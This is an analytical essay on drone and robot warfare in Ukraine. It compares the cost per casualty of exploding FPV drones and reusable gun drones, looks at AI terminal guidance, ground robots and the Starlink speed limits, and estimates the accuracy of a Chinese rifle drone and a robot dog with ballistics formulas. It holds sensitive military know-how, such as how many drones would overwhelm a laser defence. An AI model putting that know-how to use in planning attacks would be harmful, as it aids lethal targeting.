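A cruder calculation gives a higher estimate of around 13 drones, or $6,400, per Russian casualty. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and Ukraine about 50% more, or roughly 450,000. Russia had about 39,300 casualties that month, up to 90% of them from FPV drones. The estimate is probably too high, because many of Ukraine's drones were sent against vehicles, shelters and other drones.

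Even $6,400 is about a tenth of the $65,000 that Mission Control estimates Russia spends to maintain one soldier, so exploding drones can be wasteful and still be worth buying. To replace them, a gun drone has to be cheaper, and the cost per hit of exploding drones has been changing as AI takes over part of the flight.

### What AI guidance has changed

Going by Jajcay's figures, software that rescued every flight brought down by enemy jamming would have raised the success rate from 43% to roughly 62% (43 ÷ 69), assuming the rescued drones then did about as well as the others.

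Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Ukraine began fitting this guidance to short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and the larger drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports an even bigger improvement, with autonomous navigation raising the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius, not on a specific point.

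Results for one product are more modest. The Fourth Law, Azhnyuk's company, sells a guidance module that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres of the flight, according to RBC-Ukraine. It costs less than $100. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that all ten trial launches hit, but only about half of 20 attacks succeeded when a Ukrainian brigade first used the module in combat. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

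Some experienced pilots avoid the software when they can. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Watling (2025) quotes a drone commander who said his pilots would never let the software lock on while they still had video. He said it made the drones much less effective against most targets. It worked better on air defences, antennas and other drones, which have fairly regular outlines.

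Axe and the commander could both be right, since software that flies worse than a good pilot is still better than losing the drone. The software may also have improved since the commander spoke. But a truck on a road has a much more regular outline than a soldier lying in a hedge, so the software probably helps less against people than against convoys.

The overall numbers don't show a large improvement either. The Unmanned Systems Forces flew 832,000 missions and hit 168,000 targets in their first seven months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces inflict 20 billion dollar losses on Russia* (2026). By June 2026 they claimed 1.7 million missions and 360,000 targets over a full year (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Subtracting the first seven months from the full year shows that targets hit per mission rose from about 20% to 22%. The missions may include reconnaissance, so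 these percentages aren't hit rates. Still, if AI had tripled the success rate across the whole force in early 2026, the ratio should probably have risen more, unless the mix of missions also changed.

### When a gun drone would be cheaper

These figures make it possible to fill in the earlier formula for cost per enemy. If an exploding drone costs E for each attack and hits with probability p, each hit costs E ÷ p. If a gun drone costs G, fails to return from a fraction q of its flights and scores h hits per flight on average, each hit costs G × q ÷ h, ignoring ammunition. The gun drone is cheaper when

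q < (E × h) ÷ (p × G)

With illustrative values of E = $500, p = 0.4, G = $10,000 and h = 0.5, the exploding drone costs $1,250 per hit. The gun drone is cheaper only if q is below 6.25%, which means it must average more than 16 flights before the enemy, the weather or an accident destroys it. It would then hit more than eight people on average over its lifetime, compared with the eight hits that $10,000 would buy with exploding drones.

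The next table keeps h at 0.5 and varies the other inputs. The 75% and 15% are the midpoints of CSIS's ranges with and without autonomous navigation. Prices with AI guidance include $100 for the module. For the gun drone, the nearest published price is 600,000 roubles (roughly $6,500 at the time) for a reusable Russian drone with a rocket launcher. The Armourer's Bench's *Ukraine War* quotes that price from a Russian news channel. Molloy gives $20,000 for a heavy Ukrainian supply drone.

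| Case | Exploding drone's price | Its hit rate | Its cost per hit | Gun drone's price | Flights the gun drone must average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | $500 | 40% | $1,250 | $10,000 | 16 |
| Jajcay's hit rate | $500 | 43% | $1,163 | $10,000 | 17 |
| AI module, first combat results | $600 | 50% | $1,200 | $10,000 | 17 |
| AI guidance, CSIS's estimate | $600 | 75% | $800 | $10,000 | 25 |
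| No AI guidance, CSIS's estimate | $500 | 15% | $3,333 | $10,000 | 6 |
| Cheaper gun drone | $500 | 43% | $1,163 | $6,500 | 11 |
| Heavy gun drone | $500 | 43% | $1,163 | $20,000 | 34 |

Better AI guidance for exploding drones makes it harder for gun drones to compete, while heavy jamming makes it easier, at least if the gun drone can somehow keep its own link. Fibre-optic cable, unlike cheap software, also helps the gun drone compete because it raises the price of the exploding drone. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, according to Jajcay. If the cabled drone hit no more often, the gun drone would need only half as many flights to match it on cost.

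The most important number is h, the average number of people a gun drone hits per flight, and nobody seems to have published it. In the illustrative example, a drone that hits one person every ten flights would need 80 flights instead of 16, while one that hits two people per flight would need four. The Queen of Hornets crew's results don't show which rate is closer to reality, though they hardly suggest two people per flight. AI aiming is meant to raise h, so the forecast about gun drones could still come true even though today's versions lose this comparison.

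Nobody has published q for gun drones either, but there is evidence that a reusable drone can last long enough to pay for itself. According to Molloy, the Vampire, a heavy drone that drops munitions, was the most effective strike system of 2025 by Ukraine's points system. This supports Thor's idea that a machine can attack soldiers, return and attack again.

The Vampire manages this without a gun. It drops explosives, so it doesn't need a steady barrel, and a near miss may be enough. Watling notes that bomber drones usually fly at night because gunfire from the ground is dangerous to them. A gun drone needs a clear line of fire to its target, so the target also has a clear shot at the drone. To justify the rifle, a gun drone would have to hit more people than a bomber or survive longer, which may be why OM Defense Systems' customers gave theirs up.

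The model leaves out the crew's time, which may be scarcer than drones. Watling observed that Ukrainian pilots see far more targets than they can hit. A gun drone that shot three people on one flight would be valuable even if it cost more per hit, because an FPV team has to prepare and fly a new drone for each attack. A gun drone that returned to base after every shot wouldn't save the crew this time.

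### Where drones carry guns anyway

Guns on drones have done better against other drones. The first footage of a Ukrainian drone shooting down others with shotgun-like barrels appeared in December 2024, according to The Armourer's Bench, a site about the history and use of weapons. By the end of March 2025, a battalion of Ukraine's 30th Mechanised Brigade had released a video of such a drone hitting more than 20 Russian quadcopters. Similar footage was still appearing in May 2026.

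A small drone has no cover in the sky, and a few shotgun pellets can break a rotor and bring it down. The spread of the shot also makes up for poor aim. Molloy reports that an interceptor drone that destroys itself costs between $1,000 and $5,000, which may be more than its target costs, so a drone that can shoot and return is appealing. Even so, Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and shotguns are only one of the methods interceptors use, along with ramming and nets.

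Russia has tried the idea with less visible success. A Russian engineer who built a gun drone in 2024 complained that he gave it to FPV pilots, heard nothing back and wasn't sure they had tested it. A state-owned Russian developer showed a four-barrelled model in February 2025 and claimed it could find and attack targets by itself within an area. A Ukrainian maker advertised automatic firing a month later. The Armourer's Bench, which collected these claims, couldn't tell whether either side had fielded gun drones in significant numbers.

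None of this is close to Thor's sniper drone. One Russian group claimed an effective range of 20 metres for its shotgun, while Thor wanted a single aimed rifle shot from 1,000 metres. Ukrainian gun drones have also fired on infantry, with the rifle already described and, in at least one video, with shotgun barrels. A video of a drone firing at soldiers doesn't show how often such drones hit them.

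The most serious reports of gun drones used against people come from Gaza. In November 2024, Nizam Mamode, a retired British surgeon who had worked at Nasser Hospital there that year, told a UK parliamentary committee about operating on children who said a quadcopter had come down after a bombing and shot them. His account was secondhand, but he said he had heard such reports from patients day after day.

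Mamode also said he had removed small cube-shaped pellets from children's bodies, and he believed drones had fired them. Ordinary rifle bullets aren't cubes, but some explosive weapons have metal cubes packed around the charge, so those wounds may have come from a warhead. The pellets are therefore weak support for the children's accounts, though they don't show that the accounts are false.

Israel's military denies deliberately targeting civilians, but that leaves open whether its quadcopters have fired guns in Gaza and, if so, at whom. Accounts that they have are technically plausible, because Israeli companies had publicly shown gun-carrying drones before the war. The accounts don't show whether AI aimed the weapons, and they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

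### What a gun can do that a warhead can't

In the Ukrainian attacks that Watling describes, exploding drones first hold the enemy in place. Many of the drones have no particular target, but soldiers who can hear them overhead are reluctant to move. This weakens the claim that only guns can suppress an enemy. But a gun can keep firing, and just before the infantry advance, the same units need sustained fire. They prefer to get it from weapons mounted on ground robots, because whoever provides it is likely to be attacked in return.

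An FPV drone can't easily replace a gun for suppressing soldiers. It can't hover or linger over a target, according to Jajcay, and it is destroyed when it explodes. Suppressing one soldier for a minute takes up to 25 bullets, by Storr's figures, or a steady supply of $500 drones. So the need for sustained fire is a better argument for guns on ground robots than for guns on aircraft.

A gun also does less damage around its target. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The blast makes up for a near miss in a trench, but in an occupied building it also injures whoever else is in the room, so an army that wants to shoot one armed person there has a reason to prefer a gun. This advantage shrinks if the gun is inaccurate, because a bullet that misses can travel a long way and hit someone else.

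Finally, a gun drone can return without firing. An FPV pilot can also turn away at the last moment, but the drone usually has too little battery to return, so the $500 is lost whether or not it hits anyone. That gives the pilot a reason to look for another target. A gun drone's pilot can watch someone for a minute, decide that he is a farmer, and bring back the aircraft and the ammunition. Loitering munitions fall in between, since they can wait and some designs can be recovered.

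This option has legal as well as practical value, but its value depends on whoever decides whether to fire. If the children's accounts from Gaza are accurate, the operators fired when they could have held back.

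## The case that armed soldiers will still be needed

Infantry soldiers spend most of a war digging, carrying water, watching roads, fixing generators or waiting, rather than shooting. People who doubt that machines will replace them often accept that a machine may come to aim better than a soldier does, but they don't think armies need soldiers mainly for their aim.

Several versions of this view came up in the forum debate over *Drone Wars Endgame*. Horvath made the mildest claim, that cheap drones had given infantry new equipment but hadn't replaced them. Meme Marine (2024) argued that drones can't occupy territory, so an army would still need infantry to enforce an occupation, gather information by talking to people and do manual work. Meme Marine also thought that Thor's flying army couldn't deal with soldiers inside buildings and would need fixed workshops to repair its drones.

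All of this could be true even if robots shot better than every rifleman, so it doesn't count against Kokotajlo's forecast about aiming. It does bear on what Thor and Smith said about infantry becoming obsolete, though how strong an argument it is there depends on the infantry job.

### Holding ground

Holding ground can mean keeping the enemy out of it or being physically present on it. Drones already do much to keep the enemy out. Livingstone reported in February 2026 that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is one person for every 400 to 800 metres, far too few to cover the gaps with rifles, so drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery do most of the defending.

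Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said that Russian losses in the Donetsk region had reached 156 soldiers per square kilometre. He wanted more than 200, "a level of losses at which further advance becomes impossible". Drones can hold a line this way without soldiers in the field, provided they keep killing whoever enters it.

But Ukraine thinned its line because it was short of soldiers, not because it no longer needed infantry. Front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of the people they should have, and analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000. Enemy soldiers can also slip through the gaps in a thin line, as the five Russian infiltrators who died near Dobropillya presumably did. The evidence so far is that machines can replace most of the people who used to hold a line, but nobody has shown that they can replace the last dozen.

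Some forum writers go further and say drones favour the defender because they can't hold ground. Even if an attacker's drones kill everyone in a trench, the attacker still has to move people and supplies into it across open ground that the defender's drones are watching. An armoured unit, by contrast, brings its soldiers with it and can prepare for the counterattack at once.

The obvious reply is that both sides have drones, and that soldiers can use them as weapons without being replaced by them. A more convincing reason drones could still favor one side is that defenders can stay under cover while attackers have to leave theirs, so anything that makes moving targets easier to see and hit hurts attackers more.

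A Russian attempt to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022 left 485 of the 550 soldiers who took part dead or wounded, according to an estimate cited by the Australian Army Research Centre. Artillery did the damage, but a Ukrainian engineer says he directed it with a cheap commercial drone. According to the Centre's analysis, massed attacks would become largely impossible once drones could find targets by themselves.

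I think drones do mostly favour defence in Ukraine, but that supports the case for keeping infantry much less than it seems to. If drones help defenders because drones can't hold ground, then robots that can hold ground will remove the advantage. If drones help defenders because attackers have to move, attacking robots will take losses much as attacking soldiers do, but the attacker will lose machines instead of people, which is a reason to send robots first.

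### Buildings, prisoners and lost orders

Searching a house still takes people. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, describes a visit to NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that fights with ground robots. Even this unit's robots could not clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

Besides killing enemy fighters, soldiers clearing a building have to open doors, look under beds, work out who is a civilian and make sure nobody is left. The fibre-optic drones that Molloy's interviewee described can do some of the searching, and they have weakened Meme Marine's claim that drones are useless in the tunnels under cities. But a small drone can't force a cellar door or lead a family out. An army that doesn't care who is in the cellar can blow up the house, so infantry are needed for this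 job partly because of the duty to spare civilians.

The need to take prisoners is a weaker argument for keeping infantry, because at least two Russians have surrendered to NC13's robots, according to the unit's deputy commander. But a robot has little to do when a man wants to surrender, and it can't search him or dress his wounds. A person eventually has to take charge of him.

Nothing comparable exists for occupation. A patrol might find out who has been coming through a village at night by asking a shopkeeper. A robot with a loudspeaker and translation software could ask too, but the shopkeeper might not want to answer a robot. Ukraine's front line offers little evidence either way, because few civilians remain near most of it.

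Soldiers can also carry on when they lose contact with their commanders. If the bridge they were supposed to guard has collapsed, they can usually work out what their commander would want instead. When jamming cuts off a Ukrainian ground robot, it falls back on pre-programmed instructions, according to StrategyPage's *Ukraine Replacing Soldiers with Robots* (2026). Those may be enough to finish a drive or a strike on a fixed point, but they won't help much if the situation changes and the original task no longer makes sense.

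### Which countermeasures autonomy defeats

Armies would also still need infantry if they found cheap ways to stop drones. Halberstadt and Meme Marine both expected guns to do this, and Meme Marine thought inexpensive explosive shells could make conventional forces better value again. Making drones more autonomous would defeat some countermeasures but barely help against others.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Does autonomy help the drone? |
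|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Cuts the link to the pilot | Yes, if software can finish the flight |
| Loss of satellite service | Cuts the link over a whole region | Yes, on the same condition |
| Nets | Catch the drone | Hardly, since software has to find a gap just as a pilot does |
| Decoys | Draw the attack to a false target | Perhaps not, since a pilot may notice something odd that software misses |
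| Guns and lasers | Destroy the drone | Indirectly, by letting more drones attack at once |
| Fog, wind and ice | Blind the camera or keep the drone on the ground | Very little |
| Battery life | Limits how long the drone can fly or wait | Very little |

Drones that attack all at once can overwhelm the laser that Azhnyuk described to Smith, which needs about three seconds to destroy each one. If the laser can hit drones from 1 kilometre away and they approach at 100 km/h, they spend about 36 seconds within range, so it can destroy 12 of them. If 13 arrive together, one gets through. Thirteen FPV drones cost about $6,500, and the laser costs about $3 million. Today that attack would take 13 pilots, but autonomy could remove the need for most of those pilots. The calculation ignores any guns or nets around the laser, which would raise the number of drones needed.

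Autonomy helps drones most against jamming, and in late 2026 Ukraine learned that an ally could also cut the link between a drone and its operator. Many of its faster drones depend on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. On 14 October, their connections began to fail when they flew faster than 160 km/h, and a day later the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Sources in Western media blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Kyiv. The limits varied between units. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives a range of 72 to 161 km/h and quotes a specialist at a Ukrainian charity who didn't rule out a software fault.

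Several operations failed, and the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions near Huliaipole, as it told NV in *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions* covers a later, more drastic claim. SpaceX denied that it had changed anything. The 100% must refer only to missions that relied on the satellites, because the Unmanned Systems Forces counted more Russian soldiers hit in November than in September.

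At the end of November the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, linked the disruption to higher drone losses and cancelled missions, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. On 2 December Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because the contracts weren't final, as Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports.

A drone that could navigate and attack by itself would have kept flying, but no operator could have checked whether it had found the right truck. Ground robots drive too slowly for a speed limit like this to affect them, although a complete cut-off would stop any that use the same satellites. Infantry would suffer too, since Ukrainian commanders rely on the same network to direct them. But a soldier who has lost his connection can still see, shoot and decide to stay where he is.

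Weather is a more lasting problem for drones, as Russia's attack under fog in November showed. When it keeps drones from flying, soldiers or machine guns on wheels have to guard the line, though the guns' cameras also work less well in fog.

### What armed ground robots have done

The Droid's 45 days at a road junction remain the best evidence that a robot can hold a position, though it drove back under cover each evening. It kept the Russians out of the junction without always being there. Robots have also taken ground, including the Russian position mentioned in the title of RAND's article.

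In a newer operation, in July 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a single robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast on the Black Sea. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, compares it with a raid on the same spit two years earlier, when commandos from five military intelligence units landed, fought and withdrew. The robot fired on targets from the beach with a remotely operated machine gun that had AI-assisted targeting. The brigade's fighters thought it was probably the first mission of its kind in the world. Because it was a raid, it gives little evidence about whether a robot could have stayed.

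NC13 uses robots in more ordinary ways. Reuters watched its operators at a command centre in the Kharkiv region spray a line of trees with a robot's machine gun. In another operation, a robot's gunfire suppressed a Russian assault while exploding drones attacked the soldiers from above. The deputy commander praised this combination.

| Operation | What the robots did | Who controlled the guns |
|---|---|---|
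| Road junction, summer 2025 | One robot guarded it for 45 days | An operator about 10 km away |
| Near Dobropillya | Two robots and three aerial drones killed five infiltrators | Remote operators |
| Kinburn Spit, July 2026 | One robot landed from an uncrewed boat and fired on targets | Remote operators, with AI-assisted targeting |
| NC13, 2026 | One robot suppressed an assault while exploding drones attacked | Operators in a command centre |
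| Near Lyman, 2026 | 28 robots attacked, by a Russian count | Unknown |

People controlled the guns in every case where the controller is known. Some operators sit much closer than the Droid's did. A photo caption in Mukhina's *War's next tech leap* (2026) describes a robot-mounted machine gun whose operator works from a tablet in a dugout, sometimes only hundreds of metres away. Each gun also needs mechanics and someone to reload it. Using a robot clearly moves soldiers somewhere safer, but it is hard to tell how many fewer are needed, because public accounts rarely count the people who run and maintain it.

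Fighting is also a small part of what the robots do. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). If the whole army used its robots as that brigade does, they would have carried out around 530 combat missions in August, or about 17 a day. That is one a day for every 70 kilometres of the 1,200-kilometre front. The real number could be quite different, because brigades vary, but armed robots were probably still rare at the front.

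An adviser to the Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, seemed to contradict this when he said that 30% of the corps' drones take part in offensive actions. Both figures could be right, since a robot that blows itself up does one task and a supply robot may do dozens. He may also have been counting aircraft.

Bidochko writes that mines, FPV drones, rifle fire, lost signals and rough ground frequently destroy robots. In one case, a Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, and the enemy destroyed six robots on their way to fetch him. The seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot spent 12 hours collecting a wounded soldier. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

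Almost any army would rightly lose six robots to save one man. Holding a position is harder for a robot, because it has to still be there the next day. If a commander posts one robot at a time at a crossroads and loses six in a row, the crossroads is left unguarded six times. He can keep spares nearby, but they have to reach the crossroads along the same exposed road.

### The 30% target

Ukraine's Third Army Corps plans to replace 30% of its infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026. Vladyslav Sobolevskyi, the adviser mentioned above, announced the plan at a security forum in Odesa in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. People discussing the war online sometimes describe the 30% target as official Ukrainian policy, but it seems to come from this one formation. President Zelensky's national target is for the number of robots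 supplied, and he has asked industry for at least 50,000 ground robots, the Ukrainian news site ForUA reported in July.

The corps' officers have described the target differently. Sobolevskyi spoke of replacing 30% of its infantry by the end of the year. In June the deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said in an interview in 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026) that the order was to have 30% fewer people on the front edge by autumn, and that he would later like to reach 50%. Reuters, in its September report, said the aim was to replace around a third of front-line troops by the end of the year.

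The corps could meet Zhorin's target of 30% fewer people on the front edge without replacing any riflemen. Suppose that of 100 people at the front, 30 carry supplies and evacuate the wounded while 70 man the positions. The corps would meet the target if robots took over only the work of those 30. Zhorin described the programme in similar terms, saying that robots and drones had taken over supply almost completely and that he hoped they would take on some of the infantryman's tasks in the future.

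The autumn deadline has passed, and the corps doesn't seem to have published a result. Supply and evacuation missions have tripled across the army, which makes a large cut in carrying parties plausible but isn't evidence of a cut in riflemen. Any figure the corps does publish will need careful interpretation, because its brigades are short of people. Fewer soldiers at the front could mean that robots replaced them, or that nobody was available to send.

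Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now performs just 10% of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. If he is right, most of the replacement has already happened, and aerial drones did much of it. The remaining tenth probably includes the work that is hardest for machines, such as clearing trenches, so the next 30% reduction may come much more slowly than the earlier ones.

### A robot war or a better-organised army

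Ukraine's fortunes improved in 2026, and people disagree about why. Tucker credits machines in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, a short documentary for the US news site Defense One. In this account, Ukraine's forces combined air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake territory while risking fewer people.

A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* agrees that Russian pressure has become intermittent and that better use of drones is partly responsible, but gives most of the credit to Ukraine's coordination of drones with infantry and artillery, which has now improved. On this view, soldiers with rifles helped Ukrainian brigades recover.

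Few commanders have promoted robots as hard as Biletskyi. Russia was advancing steadily along 160 kilometres of front when his corps took it over, and he says his troops later stopped the advance completely. In razomua.media's *Not drones and not the number of people*, he gives more of the credit to training sergeants and letting junior leaders make decisions than to extra equipment. Although he has reasons to praise his own reforms, he had just as much reason to praise his robots.

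The way Ukraine attacks also fits RUSI's account better. Zhorin said that small groups of assault infantry do most of the work in the corps' local advances, with drones overhead and ground robots supporting them. Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands the 7th Air Assault Corps, says in *If You Want Peace, Prepare for War* (2026) that drones must lead the way for paratroopers, so paratroopers still follow them. The tenfold gap between average drone crews and the best ones supports that account too, because the drones alone don't explain it.

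The drones are still important. Without them, Zhorin's assault groups could hardly cross open ground, and a 10-kilometre front with 12 people would collapse. Machines seem to have made the improvement possible, but how much each unit gained from them depended on its training and coordination.

Ukraine's institutions haven't settled what role infantry should have. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Mission, Vision, Values* places the infantryman at the centre of all the army's changes. But Fedorov, now out of office, told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, that he wants to replace infantry with robots eventually, starting with an assault without infantry within a year. He promoted the idea with an AI-generated video of robots doing work too complicated for the ones Ukraine has.

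Khartiia, another Ukrainian unit, carried out an operation entirely with robots in late 2024, so Fedorov presumably has something larger in mind. A successful assault would show that robots can take a position, but to show that they can replace infantry, they would also have to hold it for a month, through fog and jamming, without soldiers moving in behind them.

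## How accurately machines and soldiers shoot

Kokotajlo and Thor predicted that machines would shoot better than soldiers. Developers can test this part of the forecast outside war by firing at targets from measured distances, and some in China and Israel have done so. In the best-documented test, a drone hit its target with every shot at 100 metres, but the target was a stationary board.

### Why a light aircraft shoots badly

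A gun that pushes a bullet forwards gets an equal push backwards. A typical assault rifle fires a bullet of about 4 grams at about 900 metres per second, so the bullet's momentum is

0.004 kg × 900 m/s = 3.6 kg·m/s

Firing pushes the shooter back with as much momentum as the bullet carries forward, plus some more from the powder gases. On frictionless ice, a soldier who weighs 100 kg with equipment would slide backwards at about 4 cm per second. A 20 kg drone, which has only air to brace against, would drift back at 18 cm per second. The tilt that comes with this drift matters more than the drift itself, because if the barrel turns by one degree, the bullet lands 1.7 metres from the aim point at 100 metres and more than 5 metres away at 300.

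Most of the movement from recoil happens after the bullet has left the barrel, so recoil mainly makes the next shot less accurate. A drone can avoid much of this problem by steadying itself after each shot, but then it shoots slowly.

Other errors affect even the first shot. iHLS's *A Rifle-Carrying Drone That Almost Never Misses* lists vibration, wind and the constant small movements of a hovering aircraft. Wind pushes the bullet as well as the drone. The software's estimate of the target's position or the barrel's direction may also be slightly off.

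These errors don't simply add up. If they are independent of each other, their squares do:

total spread² = rifle² + aircraft² + wind² + aiming²

The largest error therefore accounts for most of the total, and fixing a small one hardly helps. A ground robot starts with an advantage because the ground absorbs most of the recoil and the robot doesn't have to stay in the air.

### Twenty hits out of twenty

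Wuhan Guide Infrared, a Chinese maker of thermal cameras, and the Chinese military's Army Special Operations Academy published the best-documented test in the Journal of Gun Launch and Control in December 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests*, 2026). A drone carrying a standard infantry rifle hovered 10 metres up and fired 20 single shots at a chest board 50 cm square from 100 metres away (Chen, *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate*, 2026). All 20 hit, and half of them landed within 11 cm.

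The developers also fired 20 shots from 50 metres and hit with 19, according to *Armed drone achieves perfect accuracy in Chinese military tests* (Donlon, 2026). They blamed the miss on a defective cartridge. The drone can't yet fire bursts, which the developers accept could make it less effective in fast-moving combat. They haven't said whether it will enter service.

Chen overstates this accuracy by comparing it to a headshot. Half the shots fell outside a circle with an 11 cm radius, and a circle that size is wider than most people's heads. The drone shoots about as well as Storr's reasonably well-trained soldier, who manages about 10 cm at 100 metres on a range. This is impressive for an aircraft, considering that the Queen of Hornets pilots could barely control theirs at first.

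Storr's figure for a rifle in a clamp was 4 cm. If the Chinese rifle is similar, the aircraft, the wind and the aiming account for √(11² − 4²) ≈ 10 cm of the drone's 11 cm. A steadier drone would therefore shoot more accurately, while a perfect rifle would barely help.

A perfect score from 20 shots doesn't prove that a weapon never misses. If the drone's true hit rate is p, its chance of hitting 20 times in a row is p²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

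p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

so the test supports a true hit rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. To support 99% in the same way, the drone would have to hit about 300 times in a row. And the calculation allows only for luck. It assumes that the 20 shots were a fair sample of how the drone shoots, which is generous when the developers ran the test and chose what to publish.

### What happens further away

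The 11 cm figure is the half-dispersion radius, meaning that half of the shots fall within a circle of that radius, so a smaller number means better accuracy. It is more informative than the hit count because it allows a rough estimate of accuracy at other distances.

Suppose that the shots scatter evenly around the aim point in a bell curve, and that the spread grows in proportion to distance. For a half-dispersion radius R measured at 100 metres, the standard deviation in each direction at distance d is

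σ = (R ÷ 1.18) × (d ÷ 100 m)

and the share of shots that hit a square target of width W is

hit rate = [erf(W ÷ (2√2 × σ))]²

Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve within a certain distance of its middle. The formula squares it because a shot has to be close enough both sideways and vertically.

For the drone, σ is 9.3 cm at 100 metres. The formula gives a hit rate of about 99% on the 50 cm board at that distance, 67% at 200 metres and 39% at 300. At 1,000 metres, where Thor wanted his sniper drone to work, it gives 4%. Real results at long range would probably be worse, since wind and misjudged distance cause larger errors the further a bullet flies.

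Even the 67% hit rate at 200 metres is very uncertain, because the radius was estimated from only twenty shots. The true radius could plausibly be from about 7.5 to 14.5 cm, so the hit rate could be from 48% to 90%.

By the same formula, ordinary scatter at 50 metres should put fewer than one shot in a million off the board, so the miss at that distance must have had another cause. A bad cartridge, a gust or a software error would each be a reasonable explanation. A bell curve leaves out this kind of failure. Soldiers also get bad cartridges, but a complicated machine has more ways to fail than a rifle does.

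Few enemies in a firefight would offer a target as large as the board. Halving the target's width lowers the hit rate as much as doubling the distance. If someone behind a wall shows only a 25 cm square of head and shoulder, the drone's expected hit rate at 100 metres falls from 99% to 67%, and at 200 metres it is 25%.

### The robot dog

A ground robot has shot more accurately than the rifle drone. Xu Cheng and his team mounted a 7.62 mm machine gun on a robot dog and fired ten-round bursts at a human-sized target 100 metres away, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's robotic dog can shoot like a pro*. The half-dispersion radius was around 5 cm. Machine guns usually scatter their bullets much more widely, and the rifle drone can't fire bursts.

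The newspaper compares this with the M16 rifle, which it says has a factory standard of 12 cm at 100 metres, and it says skilled shooters can halve that. But nobody can shoot more accurately than the rifle allows, so the 12 cm is presumably the worst that a factory will accept, or perhaps the width of a whole group of shots. Storr's 4 cm for a clamped rifle is a more useful benchmark, and the dog comes close to it.

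The next table applies the formula to each shooter, for a board 50 cm square.

| Shooter | Half-dispersion radius at 100 m | Hits at 100 m | Hits at 200 m | Hits at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rifle drone | 11 cm | 99% | 67% | 39% |
| Soldier on a range, from Storr | 10 cm | 99% | 74% | 45% |
| Skilled M16 shooter, from South China Morning Post | 6 cm | Over 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Robot dog | 5 cm | Over 99% | 99% | 90% |

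The table treats Storr's 10 cm as a half-dispersion radius. If he meant the width of the whole group, the soldier shoots considerably better than the table shows and easily beats the drone. Either way, the 100-metre column is almost useless for deciding who shoots best, because everyone hits a still board at that distance.

The drone also hovered 100 metres from a board that couldn't shoot back. A soldier in the board's place could have shot at the hovering drone, and by the table's figures he would hardly ever miss something the size of the board at that distance. On a real battlefield the drone would have to keep moving or shoot from further away, and either would make it less accurate.

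### Guns that hit moving targets

Smash Dragon, a system from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, lets a small drone carry an assault rifle, a sniper rifle or a grenade launcher. Lappin and Binnie report in *Smart Shooter unveils multicopter gun system* that the company had finished live-fire tests and said the system could accurately hit moving as well as static targets in flight. A human operator picks a target and locks on, and the software then follows it and times the shot. The company gave no hit rate, distance or number of shots, so its claim can't be compared with the Chinese results.

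A computer may have less trouble hitting a moving person than one might expect. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers about 33 cm in the ninth of a second a bullet takes to travel 100 metres, which is far enough for a shot aimed at the middle of his chest to miss. But he can hardly change direction in that time, so software that has measured his speed can aim ahead of him. Hitting him is much harder if he drops into a ditch before the software has detected him.

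The guns that protect Kyiv face the opposite situation, a very fast target with nowhere to hide. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes Yuri Ignat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, as saying that the guns' cameras and AI "eliminate the human factor". He didn't make clear whether a person still approves each burst. The guns' first successes included the large, jet-powered Geran-5. Ignat said they are "not some kind of panacea", and that they reach a little over a kilometre and need good conditions and a suitable angle of approach.

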